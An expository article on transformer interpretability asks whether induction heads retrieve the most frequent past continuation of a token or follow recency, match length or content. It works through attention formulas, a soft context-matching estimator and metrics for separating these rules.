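# Whether attention heads retrieve frequent past continuations, and how to measure it

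## What it means for a head to retrieve a past continuation

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks) and gives each possible next token a probability. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. When a token appears a second time, some heads carry forward what followed it the first time, and the model then gives that continuation a higher probability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large web corpus for training language models, appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. That figure counts any repeat of a token, so repeats that also follow the same token as before must be rarer.

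Copying forward is simple while a token has only ever had one continuation. In the passage below "Mr" has had three, and the model is about to predict the word after the last "Mr":

> The captain asked for Mr Cole. Mr Reed was on watch, and Mr Reed did not answer. Mr Reed was asleep. Mr Shaw took the wheel, and the captain asked for Mr

In this example, each word is one token. The history is everything in the input before the current position. It contains five earlier occurrences of "Mr", whose continuations are Cole, Reed, Reed, Reed and Shaw. Reed is the most frequent continuation, with three of the five, and Shaw is the most recent. Cole has the longest match because the four tokens before it, "captain asked for Mr", are also the last four tokens of the passage. For Reed and Shaw, only "Mr" matches. Someone following the story might ignore all of this and reason from the fact that Reed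 is asleep. Do attention heads favour the continuation that followed most often, or do they pick an occurrence by recency, length of match or content?

The same conflicts occur in real prose. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" leads twice to "Dursley" and then, for the first time, to "Potter". The model became noticeably worse at predicting that "Potter" during the short stretch of training in which its copying heads formed, as one would expect if the heads were raising the probability of "Dursley". But "Dursley" was both the most frequent continuation and the most recent one, so the example doesn't show which of the two rules the heads follow, if either.

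### What a head computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each later component adds something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. The other components, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), transform the vector at one position using only that vector. At position $i$, holding token $t_i$ with embedding $e(t_i)$, the final vector is a plain sum:

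$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e(t_i) + \sum_{\text{heads } h} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs } m} m(x)_i$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, gives the same sum layer by layer. The sum leaves out a normalisation step that, for a fixed input, mostly amounts to rescaling. It makes this inquiry possible because it lets a researcher pick out one head and see what that head added.

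The usual way of writing the head itself comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_k)} \qquad\qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The formula on the left determines where the head reads. It scores each position $j$ up to and including the current position $i$ by comparing the vectors at $i$ and $j$ using $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which combines the query and key weights. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and normalizes them into attention weights that sum to one. (Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant that depends on the size of the head, but $W_{QK}$ can absorb it.) The formula on the right determines what the head writes. It multiplies the vector at each position by $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$,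 which combines the output and value weights, and sums the results, weighted by attention. Researchers call the two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

Where a head reads and what it writes are separable, which matters for measurement because an attention weight shows only where the head read. The weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads put it on the first token of the text. The value vector at such a position, which later work calls an attention sink, tends to be small, so a large weight there adds almost nothing to the head's output.

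At the end of the network the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell = W_U\, x_i^{\text{final}} \qquad\qquad p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_u)}$$

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) point out in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that this last linear step is the only place where the network's internal vectors are mapped to the vocabulary. Contributions to the logits add, so a head's effect is simple to interpret. If a head adds 1 to the logit of Reed and nothing to that of Shaw, the odds of Reed against Shaw rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, with everything else held fixed.

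A head retrieves a past continuation when it reads from an earlier occurrence or from the continuation of that occurrence, and writes towards the token that followed it.

### The induction circuit

A single layer of attention cannot properly retrieve a past continuation. In a one-layer model, the score between "Mr" at the end of the passage and "Reed" in the middle depends only on those two tokens and the distance between them. The head can give weight to "Reed" because names tend to follow "Mr" in English, but not because "Mr" came before it in this passage, since nothing at the position of "Reed" records the preceding token. Elhage and colleagues found a cruder kind of copying in a one-layer model, where by their measure 10 of the 12 heads raised the probability of whatever token they attended to.

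In a two-layer model without MLPs they found something better, which they named the induction head. It works in two steps.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position $j$ to position $j-1$ and adds a transformed copy of that token's embedding, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$, to the residual stream at $j$. The residual stream at each "Reed" in the passage then encodes both the token itself and the fact that "Mr" preceded it.

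A head in the second layer, the induction head proper, then compares the current token with those marks. Its attention score for position $j$ contains the term

$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

If training has shaped these matrices so that the term is large when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token and small otherwise, the weight goes to positions that come right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The tokens at those positions are exactly the past continuations, and the OV circuit copies them into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head's keys use the earlier head's output. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) adds that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

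Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also examined the weights directly. A matrix that maps tokens back to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both the matching term and the copying matrix. They acknowledged that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying in every sense. A later correction to the paper matters more for the passage about the captain. A software bug had hidden some links between heads, and the corrected figure shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. A mark that covers several preceding tokens could favour Cole over Reed.

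Retrieving a past continuation normally takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the continuation and the later repeat of the token before it initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to add some. Experiments support this. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on character sequences in which certain trigger characters had a continuation specific to each sequence. Once a trigger had appeared, two-layer models predicted its continuation with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key could mix in the previous position's key. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sharp improvement at using context that normally requires two layers.

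Trained models depart from the minimal two-head circuit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different route to the same result, in which an earlier head retrieves the positions of previous copies of the current token and the later head attends one step further on. In a comment published with their work, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much of a trained induction head the textbook account captures. He replaced the attention scores of heads in a two-layer model with idealised ones and measured how much of the loss increase from removing each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact single-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, which left roughly a quarter of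 the head's contribution unexplained, even in a very small model.

Tracing the weights is much harder in larger models, so for these Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence repeated in full. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Most studies since have used some form of this definition. It is a good test of whether a head retrieves at all, but nearly every token in such a sequence has only one past continuation, so the test doesn't show which one a head retrieves when there are several, as with Cole, Reed and Shaw.

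In the minimal circuit, all five continuations in that passage carry the same mark, "preceded by Mr", and nothing in the two steps distinguishes them. Three copies of Reed might outweigh one Shaw, but only if the scores are equal. They may not be, because the circuits that D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues trained in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) weight earlier contexts by how far they overlap with the current one. The classic induction route also accounts for little of the attention on prose, under two percent in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026).

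### Frequent in the input and frequent in the training text

A continuation can be "historically frequent" in the history, which is the text in the model's current context, or in the text the model was trained on. After "Mr", Reed is frequent in the history, while Smith is frequent in the training text but does not occur in the passage. The main subject here is frequency in the history, but both kinds affect the same logits and are easy to confuse.

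A transformer can use how often one token followed another in training without retrieving anything from the context. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers and goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Its logits are $W_U\, e(t_i)$, so at best it learns how often each token follows each other token in training. Every larger transformer has the same direct path, which helps make "Obama" likely after "Barack" whether or not either name appeared earlier in the context.

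*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that Nguyen (2024) could match a model's top prediction up to 68–79% of the time with rules made from short token sequences in the training corpus. This is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each token separately. The figure therefore measures how often at least one rule fits the prediction, and a rule could fit even when the model had copied the token from its input.

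Bietti and colleagues built the cleanest setting for separating what a model stores in its weights from what it retrieves from the history. Most characters in their sequences follow fixed statistics taken from Shakespeare, which a model can store in its weights. The others, called triggers, each get a continuation drawn afresh for each sequence, which the model can find only in the history. When the triggers also varied from one sequence to the next, the induction head became active on every repeated character, trigger or not, and the rest of the model determined whether to predict the retrieved character or the one that training statistics favoured. The model often predicted the retrieved character even when those statistics made it unlikely. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) also analyses a model whose output depends on both sources, which contribute at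 quite different scales. Neither result addresses frequency within the history. In the sequences Bietti and colleagues used, a trigger has the same continuation every time, so the most frequent past continuation, the latest and the only one are all the same character.

A single head can also depend on both the input and what was learned from the training text. The crude copying head from the one-layer model attends to "Reed" in the history because training made names plausible after "Mr". Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences for their definition partly to exclude such heads.

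### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose a model gives Reed a high probability at the end of the passage. A researcher might conclude that the output tracks past continuations, that a particular head reads and writes them, or that the prediction depends on that head. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

Tracking is a behaviour, so one can test for it without looking inside the model. For example, one could rewrite the passage so that "Shaw" follows "Mr" three times and "Reed" once, and check whether the model's probabilities change with the counts. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small transformers learned to predict about as well as the statistics of the current sequence allow. This shows that information about past continuations reaches the output, but it doesn't show which route the information takes, and a model with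 hundreds of heads may have many routes.

To claim that a head reads and writes past continuations, one has to inspect both its attention weights and the vector it adds. The weights should fall on the continuations (or on the occurrences before them), and the vector should raise the logits of the tokens that followed. A head can meet either condition without the other. Meeting both still doesn't show that the head affects the model's output, because later components may cancel its contribution or raise the same logits themselves.

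Dependence takes an intervention, usually ablation. The experimenter removes the head's contribution, by setting it to zero or by putting in an average or the head's output on some other input, and runs the rest of the model as normal. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect on an input $x$ is

$$s(h, x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[h \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h$ is the replacement and $M$ is whatever one cares about, such as the logit of Reed. Olsson and colleagues had ablations only for their small models, and graded their own evidence on large ones as mainly correlational.

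Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that research on model internals goes wrong when its claims need a stronger kind of evidence than it has. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl with three rungs: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. A correlation between attention on "Reed" and the probability of Reed is on the lowest rung. An ablation is on the second, but it shows only that removing this head, in this way, changes the prediction by this much on the inputs tested. More evidence is needed to show that the head is *the* mechanism, or that the effect would carry over to other texts.

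Ablation can also give both false positives and false negatives when used to test for retrieval. Removing the previous-token head should break the induction circuit, although that head only marks each position with the token before it and carries no past continuation to the current position. And if two heads both copy Reed, removing either one may change very little because the other still copies it.

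## How a head can count, and which rival rules it must be told apart from

A head can favour the most frequent continuation without counting anything. In the passage about the captain, "Mr" led to Reed three times and to Cole and Shaw once each. Suppose an induction head gives these five positions equal scores, and gives every other position a score so low that it drops out of the softmax. Each of the five then receives a fifth of the attention. The head sums what it reads, and the three copies of Reed write nearly the same vector, so that vector enters the residual stream with a weight of three fifths. If $J$ is the set of positions $j$ whose preceding token $t_{j-1}$ equals the current token $t_i$, and $n(v)$ is the number of those positions that hold the token $v$, the attention landing on $v$ is

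$$a(v) = \sum_{j \in J,\; t_j = v} A_{ij} = \frac{n(v)}{|J|}$$

The number three appears nowhere in this. Three Reeds out of five and thirty out of fifty produce the same output.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* proves that the two-step induction circuit, with one head in each layer, is enough to approximate the frequencies with which each token has followed the current one. Its output approaches the exact frequencies as the matching weights grow. A head that does this is called a statistical induction head. The paper also analyses a simplified model without softmax, in which the matching yields the count $n(v)$ itself. The softmax therefore turns counts into frequencies and discards their total.

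Trained models show some sign of this. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are small networks that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes recovered the frequencies of two- and three-token sequences more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts.

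### Six rules and a passage that separates them

Equal scores are an assumption, and a head with unequal scores may follow a quite different rule. The captain's passage can't separate all the candidates, because Cole is both the first continuation and the one with the longest match. This one can:

> The ship belonged to Mr Cole. Mr Reed took the watch, Mr Reed rang the bell and Mr Reed went below. The cook was Mr Hale. The doctor thanked Mr Dunn, and Mr Shaw ate. For the meal, the captain thanked Mr

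The match length $m_j$ at position $j$ is the number of consecutive tokens, going back from $j-1$, that match the tokens going back from $i$.

| Rule | Continuation it selects | In the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | the $v$ with the largest $n(v)$ | Reed |
| Most recent | $t_j$ at the largest $j$ in $J$ | Shaw |
| First | $t_j$ at the smallest $j$ in $J$ | Cole |
| Longest match | $t_j$ at the largest $m_j$ | Dunn |
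| Content | $t_j$ where the earlier context best fits the current one in meaning | Hale |
| Random | $t_j$ for a $j$ drawn evenly from $J$ | any of them; Reed three times in seven |

Dunn has the longest match because "thanked Mr" precedes both his name and the gap at the end. Hale is the content choice because the captain is thanking someone for a meal and Hale is the cook. For a head to select Hale by content, the word "cook" has to come before the name, because the vector at "Hale" holds information only from tokens up to that point. If the passage had read "Mr Hale did the cooking", that vector would contain nothing about food for the head to match with the current position.

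Some heads do use context in this way. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "adaptive" induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. The researchers wrote 16 sentences in which only the earlier context could determine the correct next token, and varied the order of the examples to get 32 test cases. The adaptive heads attended to the right token. The static induction heads used for comparison have no such preference in ambiguous cases. Thirty-two cases is a small test, but it is enough reason to keep content among the rival rules.

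A head that chooses at random is easy to mistake for one that tracks frequency. If a head puts all its attention on one occurrence, chosen for reasons unrelated to anything in the table, it will pick Reed in three passages out of seven. Averaged over many passages, its attention matches that of a head that always splits its attention evenly. The two differ only on single inputs, where the first attends to one position and the second to all seven.

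One formula shows how the rules relate. Let a head's attention over the positions in $J$ be

$$A_{ij} \propto \exp\big(\beta\, m_j - \lambda\,(i-j) + c_j\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the bonus for each matched token, $\lambda$ is a penalty for each token of distance, and $c_j$ measures how well the content fits. With all three at zero, attention follows frequency. A very large $\beta$ gives the longest match. A very large positive $\lambda$ gives the most recent continuation and a very large negative one gives the first. If $c_j$ dominates, the head chooses by content, or at random if $c_j$ is noise. Real heads probably sit somewhere in between, so it makes more sense to measure how strongly each term pulls than to ask which rule is the true one.

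Under this formula, a head cannot put *all* its attention on the most frequent continuation. Each score depends only on the current position and one earlier position, so two more Reeds elsewhere don't raise the score at the first. (An earlier layer could in principle record a running count at each position, but the two-step induction circuit doesn't include one.) A single head of this kind can therefore favour the most frequent continuation only by giving it attention in proportion to its frequency. If the model ends up giving Reed a probability close to 1, the increase beyond Reed's share of the attention happened after the attention step.

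### The soft context-matching estimator

D'Angelo and colleagues worked out the match-length part of this exactly, for sequences in which the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. (Such a sequence is a Markov chain of order $k$.) Their model has two layers. The first has $k$ heads, and head $r$ copies into each position the token $r$ places back, so position $j$ ends up holding $t_{j-1}, t_{j-2}, \dots, t_{j-k}$ alongside its own token. The second layer has one head, which compares these copies slot by slot with the last $k$ tokens of the input. The match mask of position $j$ lists the slots that agree:

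$$M_j = \{\, r \in \{1,\dots,k\} : t_{i-r+1} = t_{j-r} \,\}$$

Slot 1 compares the current token with the token before $j$, slot 2 compares the tokens one step further back, and so on. A mask may have gaps, since a position can match in slot 2 and fail in slot 1, whereas match length counts only the matches before the first disagreement.

Each slot that agrees adds a bonus $\beta_r$ to the attention score, so the score of position $j$ is $|\beta|_{M_j} = \sum_{r \in M_j} \beta_r$. The softmax exponentiates this score, so each bonus multiplies the position's unnormalized weight by $e^{\beta_r}$. Positions with the same mask get the same weight, so we can group them. Let $N_M$ be the number of positions with mask $M$, and $N_M(v)$ the number of those that hold the token $v$.

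The last ingredient is the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place in front of every input. In the construction it gets a fixed score $\kappa$ whatever the text is, and its vector spreads evenly over the vocabulary $V$. Adding everything up gives the soft context-matching estimator:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| \;+\; \sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M(v)}{e^{\kappa} \;+\; \sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M}$$

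When every bonus $\beta_r$ is zero, all positions weigh the same, and the head's output reflects how often each token occurs anywhere in the history (leaving out the marker). When the bonuses are very large, only positions that match in all $k$ slots get significant weight, so the head counts exact matches. Earlier theory mostly studied this second case. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), for example, gives a two-layer construction for chains of any order in which a full match scores only slightly higher than a near miss. Scaling up the scores concentrates attention on the full matches, which gives the exact counts in the limit.

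The beginning-of-sequence term works as a pseudo-count, an imaginary observation of every token. If the bonuses are all equal to a large $\beta$ and $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$, the estimator becomes

$$p(v) = \frac{N(v) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|}$$

where $N$ counts the full matches and $N(v)$ those followed by $v$. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and $\alpha = 1$. If B followed three of five matches, the estimate is 4/10, well short of the raw 0.6. If B followed thirty of fifty, it is 31/55, or 0.56. The marker competes for attention with a fixed weight, so it matters less as matches pile up. This restores some of the information that the softmax threw away, namely how much evidence there is.

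Between the extremes, the estimator mixes contexts of different lengths. To see why, give every slot the same bonus and set $\gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$. The weight of a mask with $|M|$ matched slots is then $(1+\gamma)^{|M|}$, which expands into one term $\gamma^{|S|}$ for every subset $S$ of those slots. Collecting terms by the size of $S$ (and again leaving out the marker) gives

$$p(v) = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \lambda_s\, q_s(v), \qquad \lambda_s \propto \gamma^s K_s$$

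Here $K_s$ counts the matches on any $s$ slots across the history, and $q_s(v)$ is the fraction of those matches followed by $v$. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, used in language models before neural networks, combines short and long contexts in much the same way, but its mixing weights are fixed in advance, while the head's weights adjust to each input. When the full context has never occurred before, $K_k$ is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter contexts.

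### Frequency against match length

Suppose the current context has four partial repeats in the history. Three match it in one token and are each followed by B. The fourth matches it in two tokens and is followed by C. If each matched token multiplies the weight by $w = e^{\beta}$, B gets a total weight of $3w$ and C gets $w^2$, so C outweighs B only when $w$ is above 3. At $w = 2$, B has 6 and C has 4; at $w = 5$, B has 15 and C has 25. The passage about the cook has the same structure, with Reed and Dunn as the two continuations.

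More generally, $n$ one-token matches balance a single match of $m$ tokens at $w = n^{1/(m-1)}$, so a longer match wins at a smaller $w$. In the first passage, "captain asked for Mr" gives Cole a four-token match, which outweighs the three one-token matches for Reed once $w$ exceeds about 1.44.

But a single $w$ causes trouble in long texts, because the many positions that match nothing still have a weight of 1 each. With 1,000 such positions, $w$ must be about 333 for the three B's to get as much attention as all the irrelevant text together. At that value, C outweighs B by more than a hundred to one. A head with equal bonuses that ignores irrelevant text will therefore follow the longest match nearly every time, and frequency will only break ties.

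Giving each slot its own bonus removes the problem. If a match on the current token has weight $w_1$ and a match on the one before it has weight $w_2$, B's total is $3w_1$ and C's is $w_1 w_2$. Now $w_1$ cancels, and B wins whenever $w_2$ is below 3. So a head that favours frequency in a long text needs a large bonus for matching the current token and a small one for anything further back. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that attention in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rises with match length, which suggests that the tokens further back also matter.

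The estimator does not depend on how long ago an occurrence was, so a head that follows it gives an early Reed and a late Reed equal weight. The estimator's bonuses can favour the most recent *token of the context* (slot 1 over slot 2), but not the most recent *occurrence*.

### The test against the best possible predictor

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether training produces this estimator. They generated sequences over five tokens in which the next token depends on the last two, with new transition probabilities for each sequence. They scored models by how far their predictions were from the true probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They trained three kinds of transformer for a million steps each: the construction itself, with only the bonuses trained; the same simplified architecture, with every weight trained; and an ordinary two-layer transformer with MLPs and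 normalisation.

In the first task, each two-token context had its own transition probabilities, unrelated to those of any other context. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task adds a pseudo-count of one to every count. Exact matching without the beginning-of-sequence marker did badly on short sequences, because most contexts had hardly occurred yet. The construction came close to the optimum when it either allowed partial matches, with bonuses adjusted to the length of the sequence, or kept the matching exact and added the marker. Trained models used partial matches when they had no marker and pseudo-counts when they did.

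The second task gave related continuations to contexts that end in the same token, so partial matches were informative. The best predictor for this task has no simple formula, and the researchers compared the transformers with count-based predictors that add a fixed constant. All three kinds of transformer beat all of these predictors, and the construction with only two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained models. The trained heads spread attention over full and partial matches even with the marker present. They also gave a larger bonus to slot 1 than to slot 2. This fits the task, where sharing the last token makes continuations related but sharing only the older token generally doesn't. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and say they haven't proved that the ordering is optimal.

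This is good evidence that gradient descent finds the estimator when it helps predict the training data. But the head's frequencies are weighted, so a researcher who compares attention with raw counts could miss a head that follows the formula exactly.

### From attention share to probability

In the construction, the last layer uses the head's output directly as a probability distribution, so attention of 0.75 on B means a probability of 0.75. Language models don't work like this, because their heads add to logits.

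Take two continuations, B with attention share $p$ and C with $1-p$. Let the gain $g$ be what the head would add to a token's logit if it put all its attention there, and suppose it adds nothing to any other token. The head then adds $gp$ to the logit of B and $g(1-p)$ to that of C, and the log-odds it contributes are

$$g\,p - g\,(1-p) = g\,(2p-1)$$

If B followed three times and C once, $p$ is 0.75 and faithful odds would be 3 to 1. That requires $g/2 = \ln 3$, or $g \approx 2.2$. With the same attention, a gain of 1 gives odds of only 1.6 to 1, and a gain of 10 gives about 150 to 1.

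| Share of B | Faithful odds | Gain needed | Odds at a gain of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 2.2 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.7 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.7 | 8.6 to 1 |

No single gain gets every row right, although one in the low twos works fairly well for moderate shares. The gain needed also changes when there are more than two continuations. In the captain's passage, Reed has a share of 0.6, Shaw has 0.2 and Cole has the rest. The log-odds of Reed against Shaw are therefore $0.4g$, so a gain of 2.2 gives odds of 2.4 to 1 rather than the 3 to 1 ratio of their shares. Attention that goes to a sink also lowers the effective gain.

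How serious this is for a trained model depends on what comes after the head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* notes that in practice a linear conversion from frequencies to logits can come close to the best achievable loss, which fits the upper rows of the table. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, observe that a linear step cannot in principle produce the log-probabilities an exact predictor needs, but an MLP after the head can. In the circuit they traced, most of the head's output passes through an MLP before reaching the logits.

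A model's probabilities are therefore a poor measure of how a head divides its attention. A model that gives Reed a probability close to 1 may contain a head that splits its attention three to one to one and has a high gain.

### How counting emerges in training

In 2024, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* followed small attention-only transformers as they learned to predict Markov chains with two or three states, with a new chain for each training sequence. Learning went through three phases. The models first gave every token the same probability. In the second phase, which lasted a long time, they predicted from how often each token had occurred in the sequence, regardless of what came before it. The loss then dropped sharply as they began to predict from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. By then the two layers formed an induction circuit. One-layer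 models never reached this third phase. Models with three heads per layer, trained on chains where the next token depends on the last two, went through a fourth phase, in which they used both tokens to predict the next.

The long middle phase seems to slow learning more than it helps. When the researchers changed the training data so that overall token frequencies carried no information, the models learned much faster and with hardly any pause. The middle phase also gives anyone testing heads a rival rule to consider that is missing from the table. Under this rule, a model raises the probability of every name in proportion to its total appearances in the passage. Such a model would favour Reed after "Mr" without looking at what followed "Mr" earlier, because Reed is both the most frequent continuation of "Mr" and the most frequent name in the passage.

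Gibson and colleagues found a less obvious alternative. They trained two-layer transformers, with MLPs, on a fixed set of chains over ten states, and varied the number of chains in the set. To trace the circuits, they ablated the connections between components one at a time. With more than about 94 chains, the models formed a statistical induction head and could predict chains they had never seen. With fewer, they memorised the set. A memorising model still records which token preceded which, but its second layer spreads its attention broadly over the sequence and averages everything it reads into one vector, which an MLP uses to work out which stored chain it is looking at. When the researchers swapped in the averaged vector from another sequence, the model predicted according to that other sequence's chain. (Models trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains formed the induction head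 first and then drifted towards memorising, given enough training.)

The averaging circuit can also do more than memorise. The researchers forced the second layer to attend uniformly, which prevented an induction head from forming. Given enough different chains and a large enough internal vector, the network still learned to predict new sequences from their transition frequencies. Its output closely tracked past continuations even though no head attended to them selectively.

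Akyürek and colleagues moved a step closer to language. Their sequences came from random automata, machines with 4 to 12 hidden states that emit symbols as they move from state to state, and each input contained 10 to 20 strings from the same machine. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last *two* symbols. After "nh", for example, it attended to whatever had come after "nh" before. The researchers call this an n-gram head, an n-gram being a run of $n$ tokens. In the notation used here, its idealised attention pattern is

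$$A_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\big[\,t_{i-r+1} = t_{j-r} \ \text{ for all } r = 1,\dots,n\,\big]$$

which shares attention equally among all exact matches of length $n$. It is the estimator's exact-matching extreme, without the marker. A head could have done better by attending to symbols that the machine had emitted from the same hidden state, which would be a choice by content. The layer-5 head did not appear to do so.

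The predictions are consistent with this account. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, a 12-layer transformer's output was 0.21 away from a predictor that counts what followed the last two symbols, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that received only the frequencies after contexts of zero, one and two symbols and learned how to weight them. This weighted combination resembles the mixture D'Angelo and colleagues later derived, but similar outputs don't prove that the weighting happens in the same place.

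### What carries over to language models

These results establish that an ordinary attention head can compute frequencies of past continuations, and that training produces such heads without anyone building them in. Based on these results, such a head should spread its attention over many occurrences, with more on the better matches. Akyürek and colleagues also give a reason to expect these frequencies to be useful in real text. When they built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell by up to 6.7%. Because they added those heads by hand, the improvement doesn't show that ordinary training on text produces such heads.

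The main reason for caution is that counting is the best strategy on the training data in these experiments. In a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, the order of past continuations doesn't help predict the next one once the counts are known, so training doesn't push a head to favour recent occurrences. But in prose, stories move from one character to another and a document may redefine a term halfway through, so a head trained on text can predict better by weighting recent occurrences more heavily. Experiments on Markov chains could not have revealed this weighting.

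The small models also differ from language models in scale. Five tokens form only 25 two-token contexts, so a 64-token sequence contains each one two or three times on average. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most pairs of tokens in a prompt occur there only once. There may often be just one earlier occurrence to read from, in which case all six rules select the same token. The small models also have one or a few heads per layer, and those heads have no other task, while a language model has hundreds of heads, many of which may do several things at once. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models and natural text to future work.

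## Building inputs that separate frequency from recency and match length

Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing the rival rules because they tend to predict the same continuation. A name that comes up often has probably come up recently, and a phrase that keeps recurring produces matches that are both numerous and long. Researchers therefore write artificial inputs for which the rules predict different continuations, and first check whether the whole model's output tracks past continuations.

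### Random tokens

The simplest such input is the repeated random sequence that Olsson and colleagues used to define induction heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) scored the whole model's predictions on this sequence by accuracy and mean rank. Accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy where the correct token is the model's top prediction. Mean rank is the correct token's average place when the model's vocabulary is sorted by probability. In a 125-million-parameter model they trained, accuracy improved slightly later than mean rank. Mean rank is the better measure of weak retrieval because a token can move from 50,257th place to second without changing the accuracy.

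A repeated sequence mostly tests long matches. At the tenth token of the second copy, the last ten tokens all match, and over a 50-token sequence the average match is about 25 tokens long. A model could predict the second copy well and still make little use of a match that is only one token long.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They listed 500 common English words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of each listed word coming next. They averaged over 5,000 shuffles to even out associations such as "blue" and "sky". The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. But the base version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word again, and Llama showed only a slight rise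 for the word that had followed. It makes sense to run this check first, because a flat response can't distinguish between the rival rules.

### Induction strength

Suppose B followed A in the history, and the input ends in A. The probability of B alone doesn't show how much the history contributed, since B may be a common token or a natural successor to A. Induction strength compares the intact history with a shuffled one, which has the same tokens in random order, apart from the final A. If $p$ is the probability of B after the intact history and $p'$ its probability after the shuffled one, then

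$$S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $p' = 0.02$, the two log-odds are $-0.85$ and $-3.89$, so $S$ is about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means the odds of B have risen about 21-fold.

Log-odds are more useful here than a difference in probabilities because of how they relate to logits. The log-odds of B are

$$\ln\frac{p(B)}{1-p(B)} = \ell_B - \ln\sum_{u \neq B} e^{\ell_u}$$

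If the intact order adds 3.0 to B's logit and changes no other logit, $S$ is 3.0 regardless of B's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.0001 would rise to only 0.002, a change that is hard to see on a plot of probabilities.

When A has had two continuations, B and C, induction strength has a flaw. Anything that raises C's logit lowers the log-odds of B, even if B's own logit hasn't moved. For these histories it's better to compare the two directly:

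$$D = \ln\frac{p(B)}{p(C)} = \ell_B - \ell_C$$

All the other tokens cancel. $D$ is positive when the model prefers B and negative when it prefers C.
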